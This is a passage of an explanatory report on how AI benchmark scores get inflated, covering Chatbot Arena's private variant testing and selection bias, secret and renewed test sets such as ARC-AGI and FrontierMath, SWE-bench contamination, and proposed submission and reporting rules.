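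Whether such gaps affect a model's rank depends on how Arena handles ties. In 2025, a model's rank was one plus the number of models that were better by a statistically clear margin, so several models could share a place. By March 2026, Arena no longer allowed ties, according to Hays and colleagues. Without ties, even two identical models must get different ranks, and a few points gained by luck are more likely to change a model's rank.

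### 100 points or 11?

The dispute over the size of the effect was mainly about a simulation. Singh and colleagues calculated how far the best of a developer's variants would score above the variants' average rating, which they set at 1200. In their revised paper, the gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version, since it is the one LMArena attacked. Neither figure appears in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

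LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated variants differed from one another, an amount the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This is a strong objection to the 100-point figure. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the best of 10 to score 100 points above the average, and that is wider than the gap between first and twentieth place in 2026. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, which is less extreme but still an assumption. Only Arena and the developers have the private ratings of real variants needed to check it.

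LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points through luck alone. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues did a similar calculation for 50 identical variants and got 17.7 points. They used the √(2 ln *N*) rule, which gives too high a multiplier for a search of this size. The exact multiplier, 2.25, gives 14.3 points, only about 3 more than LMArena's estimate.

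Singh and colleagues consider identical variants unrealistic and prefer an example in which the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows the results of the selection bias formulas for both cases, with 3,000 votes per variant.

| Variants tested | Identical variants: gain, all luck | Variants that differ: total gain | Part of that gain due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
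| 2 | 3.6 points | 12 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 9.8 | 32 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 42 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 47 | 4.3 |

When the variants really differ, most of the gain is real. About 43 of the 47 points in the last row would remain however many new votes came in. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain selection bias and warn that it would persist even with unlimited votes. LMArena has the better argument on this point, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

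Even if no score is inflated, a developer who tests 27 variants has an advantage over an equally skilled one who tests a single model. The second developer also has several candidates at the end of training, but must choose one without knowing which Arena's voters prefer. In the example, that choice could lower its rating by about 40 points. This objection is about fair access to the test, though, and estimating each model's rating more accurately wouldn't resolve it.

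### How quickly fresh votes remove the luck

LMArena also argued that any bias soon disappears because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. New votes are unbiased, since nobody used them to choose the model. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the remaining bias is roughly

$$\text{bias} \times \frac{\text{old votes}}{\text{old votes} + \text{new votes}}$$

An 11-point bias after 3,000 votes would fall to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 5.5 after 3,000 new votes. Reducing it to about one point would take 27,000 new votes. A popular model could receive that many, but not quickly, and journalists and investors pay most attention to the rating in the first few days.

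Leaving out the votes from private testing would solve the problem immediately. Hays and colleagues note that if the public rating uses only new votes, private testing gives a developer no advantage from luck. The rating would be noisier at first, but just as likely to be too low as too high.

### Who could test in private?

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy" for preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said large companies tested more because they built more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

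The published policy and Cohere's nine tests are hard to reconcile with a secret arrangement for favoured developers. But in the same reply LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, so the old one evidently hadn't made this clear. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only by talking to the organisers in late 2024, and some of Cohere's nine tests were part of their investigation. Developers who didn't know they could enter several variants wouldn't have asked to. This may be one reason the researchers found no private models from universities, though small laboratories also have fewer models to test.

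Both sides agree that LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models, so the scores of rejected variants stay hidden. This is the most important fact for judging selection bias, because an outsider who sees a rating of 1417 can't tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

### The prompts as training data

Private tests also give developers data. Every battle sends a real user's prompt to two models, and a company that runs its own model can record every prompt the model receives. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers must rely on public data or ask LMArena for 20% of the conversations involving that model. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

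Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena objected that they had left out open-weight models such as Llama, and that the true share for open models was 40.9%. The two open categories in the revised paper add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains about the numbers. OpenAI and Google together received roughly two-fifths of the data, about the same share as some 124 open models from many developers.

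The site's choice of which models to show contributed to this. On one day in February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers recorded. A private Google model called "enigma" appeared in 52 of 152 on a day in January. For the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, the highest figure on any day was 6 of 175. Comparing each developer's best day exaggerates the difference somewhat, because a developer with more models has more chances of a high figure. Anthropic's older Claude 3 Opus appeared in only 3 of 175 battles, so the difference wasn't simply between commercial and free models. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users then enjoy the site more. That is a good reason for a website, but the policy also gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

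To test whether a company could use this data to raise its rating, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, changing only how much of the training mixture came from Arena battles. They tested each version on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark that LMArena built from difficult user prompts. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

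| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled (the 112% improvement the paper reports), while accuracy on MMLU's exam questions fell slightly. The team did not try to tune the mixture, so a company with more data might do better.

LMArena replied that Arena-Hard differs from Arena because it uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that developers built for many purposes. The two tests might disagree about a model trained specifically on Arena data, because GPT-4o, the Arena-Hard judge, might rate its answers higher than people would. The experiment makes it likely that such training raises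 scores on the real leaderboard, but it doesn't show by how much.

Repeated prompts could also help developers. Among 197,217 conversations that reached Cohere's models through Arena, about a fifth of the prompts each month were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. A developer who keeps one month's prompts therefore has some of the next month's test. This resembles contamination, but it is less damaging than on a test with fixed answers, because the developer doesn't know who will vote or what the other model will write.

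It is debatable whether a model trained this way has an inflated score. The model does satisfy Arena's users better, and most of them presumably ask things that other people ask too. Maverick shows the risk, because it won votes partly for its tone and formatting, which a company choosing a model for legal research has little reason to care about.

### Retired models

Arena can't keep showing every model it has ever tested, but its failure to announce many retirements is harder to defend. LMArena's public list of retired models had 47 names in 2025, while Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models. The difference between the groups is modest and may partly reflect the models' age and quality.

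Retiring models can distort ratings if users' questions change over time. Singh and colleagues simulated battles among four models on two kinds of task, with most early battles on the first kind and most later ones on the second. Model D was weak on the first kind and strong on the second. When D stayed for the whole period, its later wins raised its rating. When they retired it halfway, its rating mostly reflected the task it was bad at, and the order of the other three models changed too.

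The simulation shows that this could happen on Arena, where the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. It doesn't measure how often this happened, and its invented models were extreme, with B beating D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. Arena says it reweights the votes to correct for showing some models more than others, but reweighting can't supply the votes that a retired model would have received on newer questions.

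### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, adopts one of them in full.

| Recommendation | Policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Arena gives results for unreleased models to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a model during the test. |
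| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Every developer may test several, "subject to our system's constraints". |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer version exists or others are cheaper and better. |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Partly addressed. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often. |
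| List all the models that have left the leaderboard | Adopted. Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battles. |

The most useful change for reducing the effect of luck, which wasn't on the list, is that Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary after release until it has "enough fresh votes". In its 2025 reply, LMArena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes. The 2026 rule covers every privately tested model but no longer specifies a number of votes. It also doesn't specify that the final rating will exclude the earlier votes, so some of the bias may remain after the label is removed.

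The policy also allows a rating to appear after as few as 1,000 votes, though Arena says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the top-scoring of 10 identical variants would be rated about 17 points too high on average, and the top-scoring of 50 about 25 points too high. LMArena's estimate of 11 points assumed three times as many votes.

Several new rules make a repeat of the Maverick case less likely. A developer can list a model shortly before its public release, but must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical and must release the model within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Developers must also keep any new model available for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or suppress the score.

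Outsiders still can't count the private tests. Arena publishes its ranking code, a record of changes to its methods, and some of its votes, so anyone can check how votes become ratings. But correcting a new model's rating for selection requires knowing how many variants its developer tried, and the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose that. The policy does require at least one public model in every battle and only public models in at least 20% of battles, so up to 80% of battles can include a private model.

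Collecting fresh votes also doesn't prevent a developer from publicly releasing several near-identical models and benefiting from whichever ranks highest by chance. Hays and colleagues simulated this by treating Arena's ratings of January 2026 as the true ones and generating new votes. Some models gained seven places or more from a single extra copy, and the gains were larger in categories with fewer votes, such as coding. This strategy is more conspicuous than private testing because every copy has to be public, but a company could release slightly different versions under different names.

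Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. No model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. If Cohere had ranked the first of its two Aya copies on top and that copy had scored 1052, the second copy's 1069 would have been lowered to 1052. If the top copy had scored 1069, it would have kept that score. Because the developer must rank the copies before the votes come in, its best score is no higher on average than it would have been with one copy.

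Developers might not rank their models honestly. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one may care most about leading among open models. It could rank the open model first so that an unlucky result for the closed model doesn't lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest a version that ignores the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell two models apart.

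## Do private or regularly renewed test sets prevent inflated scores?

Chatbot Arena constantly gets new questions from its users. Most other benchmarks have a limited supply, because someone has to write each question and check its answer. Organisers try to keep these benchmarks useful by keeping the questions secret or replacing them regularly. Both measures work well against training on the test, but they do much less to stop developers from choosing among model variants by score or publishing only their good results.

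### What secrecy blocks

A developer who has never seen the questions in a private test set can't train on them, or write rules for particular tasks as STeP's developers did for WebArena. The developer also can't run the test many times in secret, because whoever holds the questions has to produce every score.

Even when a test is secret, each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a developer can use the scores to pick a winner. Suppose a company asks an organiser to score five versions of a model on a secret test of 120 tasks, and each version would solve 50% of such tasks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be about 2.4 points too high on average. On a public test with 500 questions, picking the best of the five would add only 1.2 points. Secret tests are often small because good unpublished questions are expensive.

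Keeping a test set private also doesn't stop a company from leaving a bad score out of its announcement. The public won't see that score unless the test's organiser publishes it.

### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The foundation divides its tasks by how many people can see them.

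Anyone can download the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), it also has 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 private ones. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which requires sending those tasks to the companies' servers. It keeps the private tasks for the final scoring of its annual contest, and only a few trusted people can see them.

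During the 2025 ARC Prize contest, the website showed live scores on the hidden semi-private tasks, and the organisers scored the hidden private tasks once, after entries had closed (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2025). The 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, or about ten each. As in other Kaggle competitions, the single final score removes the luck in a team's best live score.

The table compares these arrangements with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark discussed below.

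| Test set | Who has the questions | Who runs the test | What a developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, public | Everyone | Anyone | Every answer, and as many scores as it wants |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private, in the contest | ARC Prize | ARC Prize, on Kaggle | A score for each entry |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private, for commercial models | ARC Prize, and the company whose servers receive them | ARC Prize, through the company's servers | A score for each model and setting tested |
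| ARC-AGI-2, private | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties | ARC Prize, on Kaggle | One score, after the contest closes |
| FrontierMath, main set | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Either of them | For OpenAI, every answer and as many scores as it wants |
| FrontierMath, holdout | Epoch AI has everything, OpenAI only the questions | Epoch AI | The scores Epoch AI reports |

*ARC Prize Verified*, the ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy, is also meant to limit selection and selective reporting. Under the policy, companies should not expect repeated tests while they improve a model. The foundation publishes the results of pre-release tests within 30 days of a model's release, and no sponsor can delay publication. It also discloses when it has left out the result for one of a model's reasoning settings. A company could still have several versions tested and release only the best, if the foundation agreed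 to test them all. The foundation also runs each test only once, and with 120 tasks and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points.

Comparing public and hidden scores can reveal memorisation. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq, a company that builds software around other companies' models, found that many language models do significantly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, and often they aren't. The foundation expects models to score higher on the public set than on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, but lower on the public set of ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks are small games with unexplained rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that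 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. Since this is the opposite of what the foundation expects, the model may have had some familiarity with the public games, though with scores this low the difference may also be luck.

The foundation verifies an outside submission on ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. This is strict for such a small test. A system with a true accuracy of 50% and no tuning on the public set would miss that range by chance about half the time, even if its public score were exactly 50%.

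Zeng and colleagues' system scored 99% on the public games in July 2026, a figure that ARC Prize had not verified. They ran every game with one model, reran the games that scored below 80 with a second model, and kept the higher score for each game. Developers could apply this rule to a hidden set only if they were told the score for each game. Most of the 99% surely comes from the system rather than the rule, but only a hidden test would show how much of that performance carries over to new games.

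### Overfitting to questions nobody has seen

Chollet and colleagues believe that models now overfit even to ARC's hidden tasks. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours ARC uses. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. The hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones, so training on the public tasks helps with both. Chollet and colleagues can't tell whether companies did this deliberately or how many points it added.

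Whether such a score is inflated depends on what it is supposed to estimate. It may be correct as an estimate of accuracy on new ARC puzzles. But ARC's designers want to measure how well a system handles problems it couldn't prepare for, and the score is too high for that purpose, because a developer can prepare for the type of question even when the particular questions are secret.

### When the questions pass through a company's servers

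Most leading models run only on their developers' computers. To test one, an organiser has to send it the questions, and the developer could keep them. The developer wouldn't receive the answers, but it could pay experts to work them out, or ask a model each question several times and use the most common answer.

The evaluator doesn't want to hand over the test questions, and the company doesn't want to hand over a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem.

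ARC Prize relies mainly on contracts that require every company it tests not to retain any data. It also turns off web search during tests, since a model's search queries could reveal the tasks to other websites. The foundation calls the set semi-private because it accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

In 2026, Anthropic made such an agreement impossible by requiring every user of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, and some other evaluators also withheld their private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI. The retention rule was one of several protective policies for the model, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted the test questions. As a result of the rule, however,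 the benchmark with the better-protected questions had no score for a leading model.

Evaluators who test a model through a company's servers also have to trust the company about which model is answering. Anthropic's safety filters sent some of Fable 5's prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the Claude Code program, the switch appeared only in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had done each task.

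Technical protections are stronger when they are available. An organiser can run a downloadable model on its own computers, so the questions are never sent outside. Contest entries can run on a machine without an internet connection. When both the model and the test are secret, the two sides could use a secure enclave, a part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read the data inside. The company would load its model, the organiser would load its questions, and only the score would come out. Both would have to trust the hardware and agree on the program that runs in it, and running a very large model this way is harder than sending questions to a website.

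### Who had FrontierMath's answers?

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 without publishing the questions. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on it. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout that was still being finished, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's permission to share the problems with other companies. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about.

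OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to an Epoch AI statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this agreement. But an agreement not to train on the problems doesn't obviously cover using them to choose between versions of a model. A developer with about 250 problems and their solutions could score 20 checkpoints on them and announce only the best result. If each checkpoint had a true accuracy of 25% and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, this selection alone would raise the announced score by about 2.3 percentage points on average. It is unknown whether OpenAI did anything like this. Its rivals couldn't have, since they had no access to the solutions.

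Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). The holdout was a sensible addition, but 50 problems can only detect a large discrepancy. For a model with 25% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between a score on 250 problems and one on 50 is about 6.7 points, so the holdout score would have to be about 13 points lower to be clear evidence of a problem. Selection among checkpoints would almost never produce a gap that large, though memorising the solutions easily could.

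Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, published 2,500 questions and kept others back to check whether models had overfitted to the published ones. Outsiders can inspect most of the test, and the large public set gives precise scores. However, the hidden questions don't lower inflated scores on the public set, and they help only if someone regularly tests models on them and publishes the difference between the two scores.

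### New questions by date

Another approach is to publish the questions but keep replacing them. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so an evaluator can test a model fairly by using only problems published after its training ended. LiveBench, which covers several subjects, periodically adds new questions and retires old ones.

A model finished before the test questions were written can't have memorised them, and its developer can't have used them to choose a checkpoint or a prompt. This protection ends once the developer uses scores on the new questions to adjust the model or choose among checkpoints.

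An evaluator also needs to know when the model's training ended. Developers don't always give an exact date, and they may update a model later without changing its name. New problems can also closely resemble old ones, since people who write contest problems often reuse ideas.

Regularly renewing a test set makes each test smaller. Suppose a benchmark gains 40 new problems a month. An evaluator who uses only the last three months has 120 problems, so the score of a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 4.2 points. Using a whole year gives 480 problems and halves the error to 2.1 points, but then every model whose training ended less than a year ago may have seen some of them. The newest models, which attract the most interest, always have the fewest problems that were published after their training ended.

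Changing the questions also makes it hard to follow progress over time. Suppose a 1,000-question benchmark replaces 200 of its questions, and a model scores 10 points lower on the new ones than on those they replaced. Its overall score drops by two points although the model is the same. A newer model that matches the old score on the new version is better than the first model, even though the two scores are equal. Organisers can correct for this by retesting older models, but companies eventually withdraw those. Organisers can also keep some questions in every version as a common measure, but those questions then become the most exposed. Renewal affects rankings less, because models tested on the same version are still comparable.

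ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case of renewal because it changed the type of task entirely. When it came out in March 2026, the best verified score for a leading model on its semi-private games was 0.51%. Comparing that figure with ARC-AGI-2 scores doesn't show how much models had improved.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks, 56 public and four private, to find features that keep a benchmark useful for longer. They call a benchmark saturated when it no longer reliably separates the top models and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, although they say saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

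To measure this, they take the gap between the first and fifth scores, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub>, and divide it by the standard error of the difference:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues advise organisers not to rely on secrecy alone.

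The index's values depend heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. A test of 1,000 questions therefore counts as one of about 32. The last column below shows the index recalculated with the ordinary standard error.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the ordinary standard error |
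|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. The order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them kept the same label. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for concluding that half of them have stopped working. LiveBench is the most saturated of these five either way, so regular renewal evidently didn't prevent its leading models from getting similar scores.

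Saturation measures how close the top scores are to each other, while inflation is how far a score exceeds the model's true accuracy, so the finding about private benchmarks isn't evidence that secrecy fails to prevent inflation. Suppose the true accuracies of five models range from 80% to 82%. On a private test, their scores match these accuracies. On a public test, all five have trained on the questions and gained five points, so their scores range from 85% to 87%. The gap between first and fifth is two points on both tests, and the saturation index is almost the same, even though every public score is five points too high. If only the leader had trained on the questions, the gap would grow to seven points, and the public test would count as less saturated than the private one.

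Four private benchmarks are also too few to show that secrecy has no effect even on saturation. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%.

Scores on a private test can also approach the maximum because models get better at it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in that year's contest scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The teams had never seen those tasks, so memorised answers can't explain the gain, though some of it may come from greater familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

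### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

One problem with SWE-bench Verified was that its tasks came from public software projects. In each task, a model must fix a real bug, and hidden tests from the project check the fix. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

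OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one of two reasons. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, looking for signs of memorization. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their original solutions. Gemini reproduced one task's description and the exact code change when given only the task's ID.

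The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly could still fail.

The faulty questions gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers, although such questions usually lower scores. A model that had memorized the original solution would produce the required name and pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one of them its reasoning included a memorized detail from the project's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, roughly as much as the rise in the top score over the previous six months, from 74.9%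 to 80.9%.

Hiding the list of 500 tasks could have prevented only part of this. It would have kept models from learning the benchmark's own files, but the bugs, their fixes and the release notes were already public, and developers train on public code. To prevent that too, the organisers would have needed tasks that had never been published, which OpenAI now recommends. Secrecy also wouldn't have fixed bad tests, which even privately written tasks can have.

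SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI recommended, soon had the same problem. It showed fewer signs of memorisation, but the top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, five months after making it.

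### Who checks a secret test?

Errors in a private test set may go uncorrected for years because nobody outside the organisation can see the questions. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks but not the ones drawn from private code, so outsiders can't tell whether those are any better. If 5% of a private test's answers are wrong, a model that wasn't tuned on the test can't be expected to score above 95%, and readers may mistake this ceiling for a limit of the models.

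A private test set doesn't protect readers from inflated scores when the developer being scored owns it. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, without describing what the benchmark contained or testing any rival. Keeping the questions secret stops other companies from training on them, but the owner can still tune on them as much as it likes.

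Independent organisers can replace some of the scrutiny lost when tests are private. ARC Prize had members of the public attempt every ARC-AGI-2 task and kept only those that at least two people had solved, which is good evidence that the tasks are solvable. It publishes its testing software and names its donors, some of which are AI companies. An outside panel of academics reviews its methods, though not each result. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard, including those based on private tests, to publish an audit trail.

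The best compromise is probably to keep questions secret while they are in use and publish them when they are replaced. Developers can't train on the questions in time to benefit, and anyone can later check the answers and recalculate the scores. But the organiser has to pay for a new set of questions each time. That is manageable for short puzzles or contest problems, but much harder for a benchmark like FrontierMath, where each problem takes an expert mathematician to write and another to check.

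## Which rules for submission and reporting would reduce the inflation?

Rules about how developers submit models and report results cost much less than writing new questions. They can also address two problems that remain when questions are kept secret, which are choosing a model by its test score and publishing only the good results. The most effective rule would probably be to make developers name their final model before anyone scores it on unused questions, and then publish the score whatever it is. Few leaderboards do this. Most of the alternatives depend on developers honestly reporting how many attempts they made.

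### A required validation set

If a benchmark has its own validation set, developers can use it to compare prompts and checkpoints, so they have less reason to tune on the test set. Setting aside 100 of 600 questions for validation raises the standard error of a 70% test score only from 1.9 points to 2.0. But the same score on the 100 validation questions has a standard error of 4.6 points, which makes it a poor guide to the best checkpoint. Developers will be tempted to use the 500 test questions instead, and they can if the answers are public. MLE-bench's leaderboard excludes entries that used test feedback, but it relies on developers to disclose this.

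*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) recommends that leaderboards publish each model's validation score next to its test score. Anyone who rebuilds the model can then check their version against the published validation score without using up a submission. The two scores might also reveal test-set tuning, because a tuned entry's test score should be unusually high compared with its validation score. But the gap would be weak evidence about any single entry. With 500 questions in each set, its standard error is 2.9 points, about as large as the biggest average inflation that Fregonara and colleagues measured.

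### Limits on submissions

Submission limits work best against developers who learn from each score. In the majority-vote attack on 4,000 yes-or-no questions, 400 submissions added ten points to the score of random guesses, while 20 would add about two. Limits do less to reduce inflation from chance, because the first few variants produce most of the expected excess.

Kaggle and GLUE limit the number of submissions. Dodge and colleagues think that public leaderboards with such limits helped language research avoid some of the "replication crisis" seen in psychology and medicine. The limits are a nuisance for honest teams, who can lose a submission to a formatting error, and dishonest teams can get around them by opening several accounts.

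A limit on attempts is also impossible to enforce if developers can run the test themselves. They can score most versions of SWE-bench on their own computers, but they must use the organisers' tool to score the Multimodal version, whose tasks include images. The organisers could therefore count attempts only on that version.

### Naming the final model in advance

Medical researchers register a trial before they see its results. A leaderboard could do much the same:

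1. The developer fixes the model, prompt, tools and number of attempts, and lists the benchmarks it will report.
2. It gives the organiser a dated record of these choices, with a digital fingerprint of the model's files. This is a short code that would change if the files did, and it reveals nothing about the model.
3. The organiser runs the test once and publishes the result.

A developer could compare a thousand variants on its own data first, and the expected excess would still be zero. The developer also couldn't drop a benchmark after a bad result.

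The main drawback is that one bug can ruin the only official score. Organisers would have to allow reruns for technical faults, which creates a loophole, since developers look much harder for bugs after a disappointing score than after a good one. A company could also register 20 near-copies as separate models, although everyone would then see all 20 scores. If the test is public, the developer can run it in private before registering, so the rule does little to reduce inflation unless the questions are hidden or new.

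Dodge and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal by Sculley and colleagues that researchers keep a time-stamped record of their results throughout a project. Kaggle comes close to this by requiring contestants to choose their final entries before they see the private scores. Arena's rule that the listed and released models must match doesn't limit how many versions the developer tested earlier. No major language model leaderboard appears to require full registration.

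### Publishing every score, or at least the count

If a developer discloses how many variants it tried, readers can estimate how much luck may have added to the reported score, though they also have to guess how strongly the variants' errors were correlated.

The full list of scores is more useful because it shows how much the variants differ. Suppose a developer lists the scores of 20 variants, all about 70% accurate, on a 500-question test. If the variants' results have a correlation of 0.8, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. If the listed scores have roughly that standard deviation, the winner's lead over the others will probably disappear on new questions. If their standard deviation is two points, about four-fifths of the lead is probably real.

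Companies have reasons to resist listing the variants they tested, since the list would show competitors how they develop their models. It is also unclear what counts as a variant. A developer could report three official submissions and leave out the 200 checkpoints that a script scored. A workable rule would count every candidate whose test score influenced a decision by a person or a program.

Developers have rarely disclosed how much tuning they did. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a language technology conference. Of these, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the range of settings searched. Martinez (2025) found that SWE-bench doesn't require detailed documentation with submissions, so it is often unclear how an entry works, let alone how many versions its developer tried.

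### Reporting by search budget

Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to show how much a search contributed to a score. The developer publishes the best validation score it would expect after one trial, two trials and so on, rather than only the best score it found. This requires no extra training, because the developer already has the scores from the search.

For example, a team tries five random settings for each of two models. Model A scores 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%. Model B, which is more sensitive to its settings, scores 58%, 62%, 68%, 74% and 78%. The expected best of *n* trials is

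$$\hat{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

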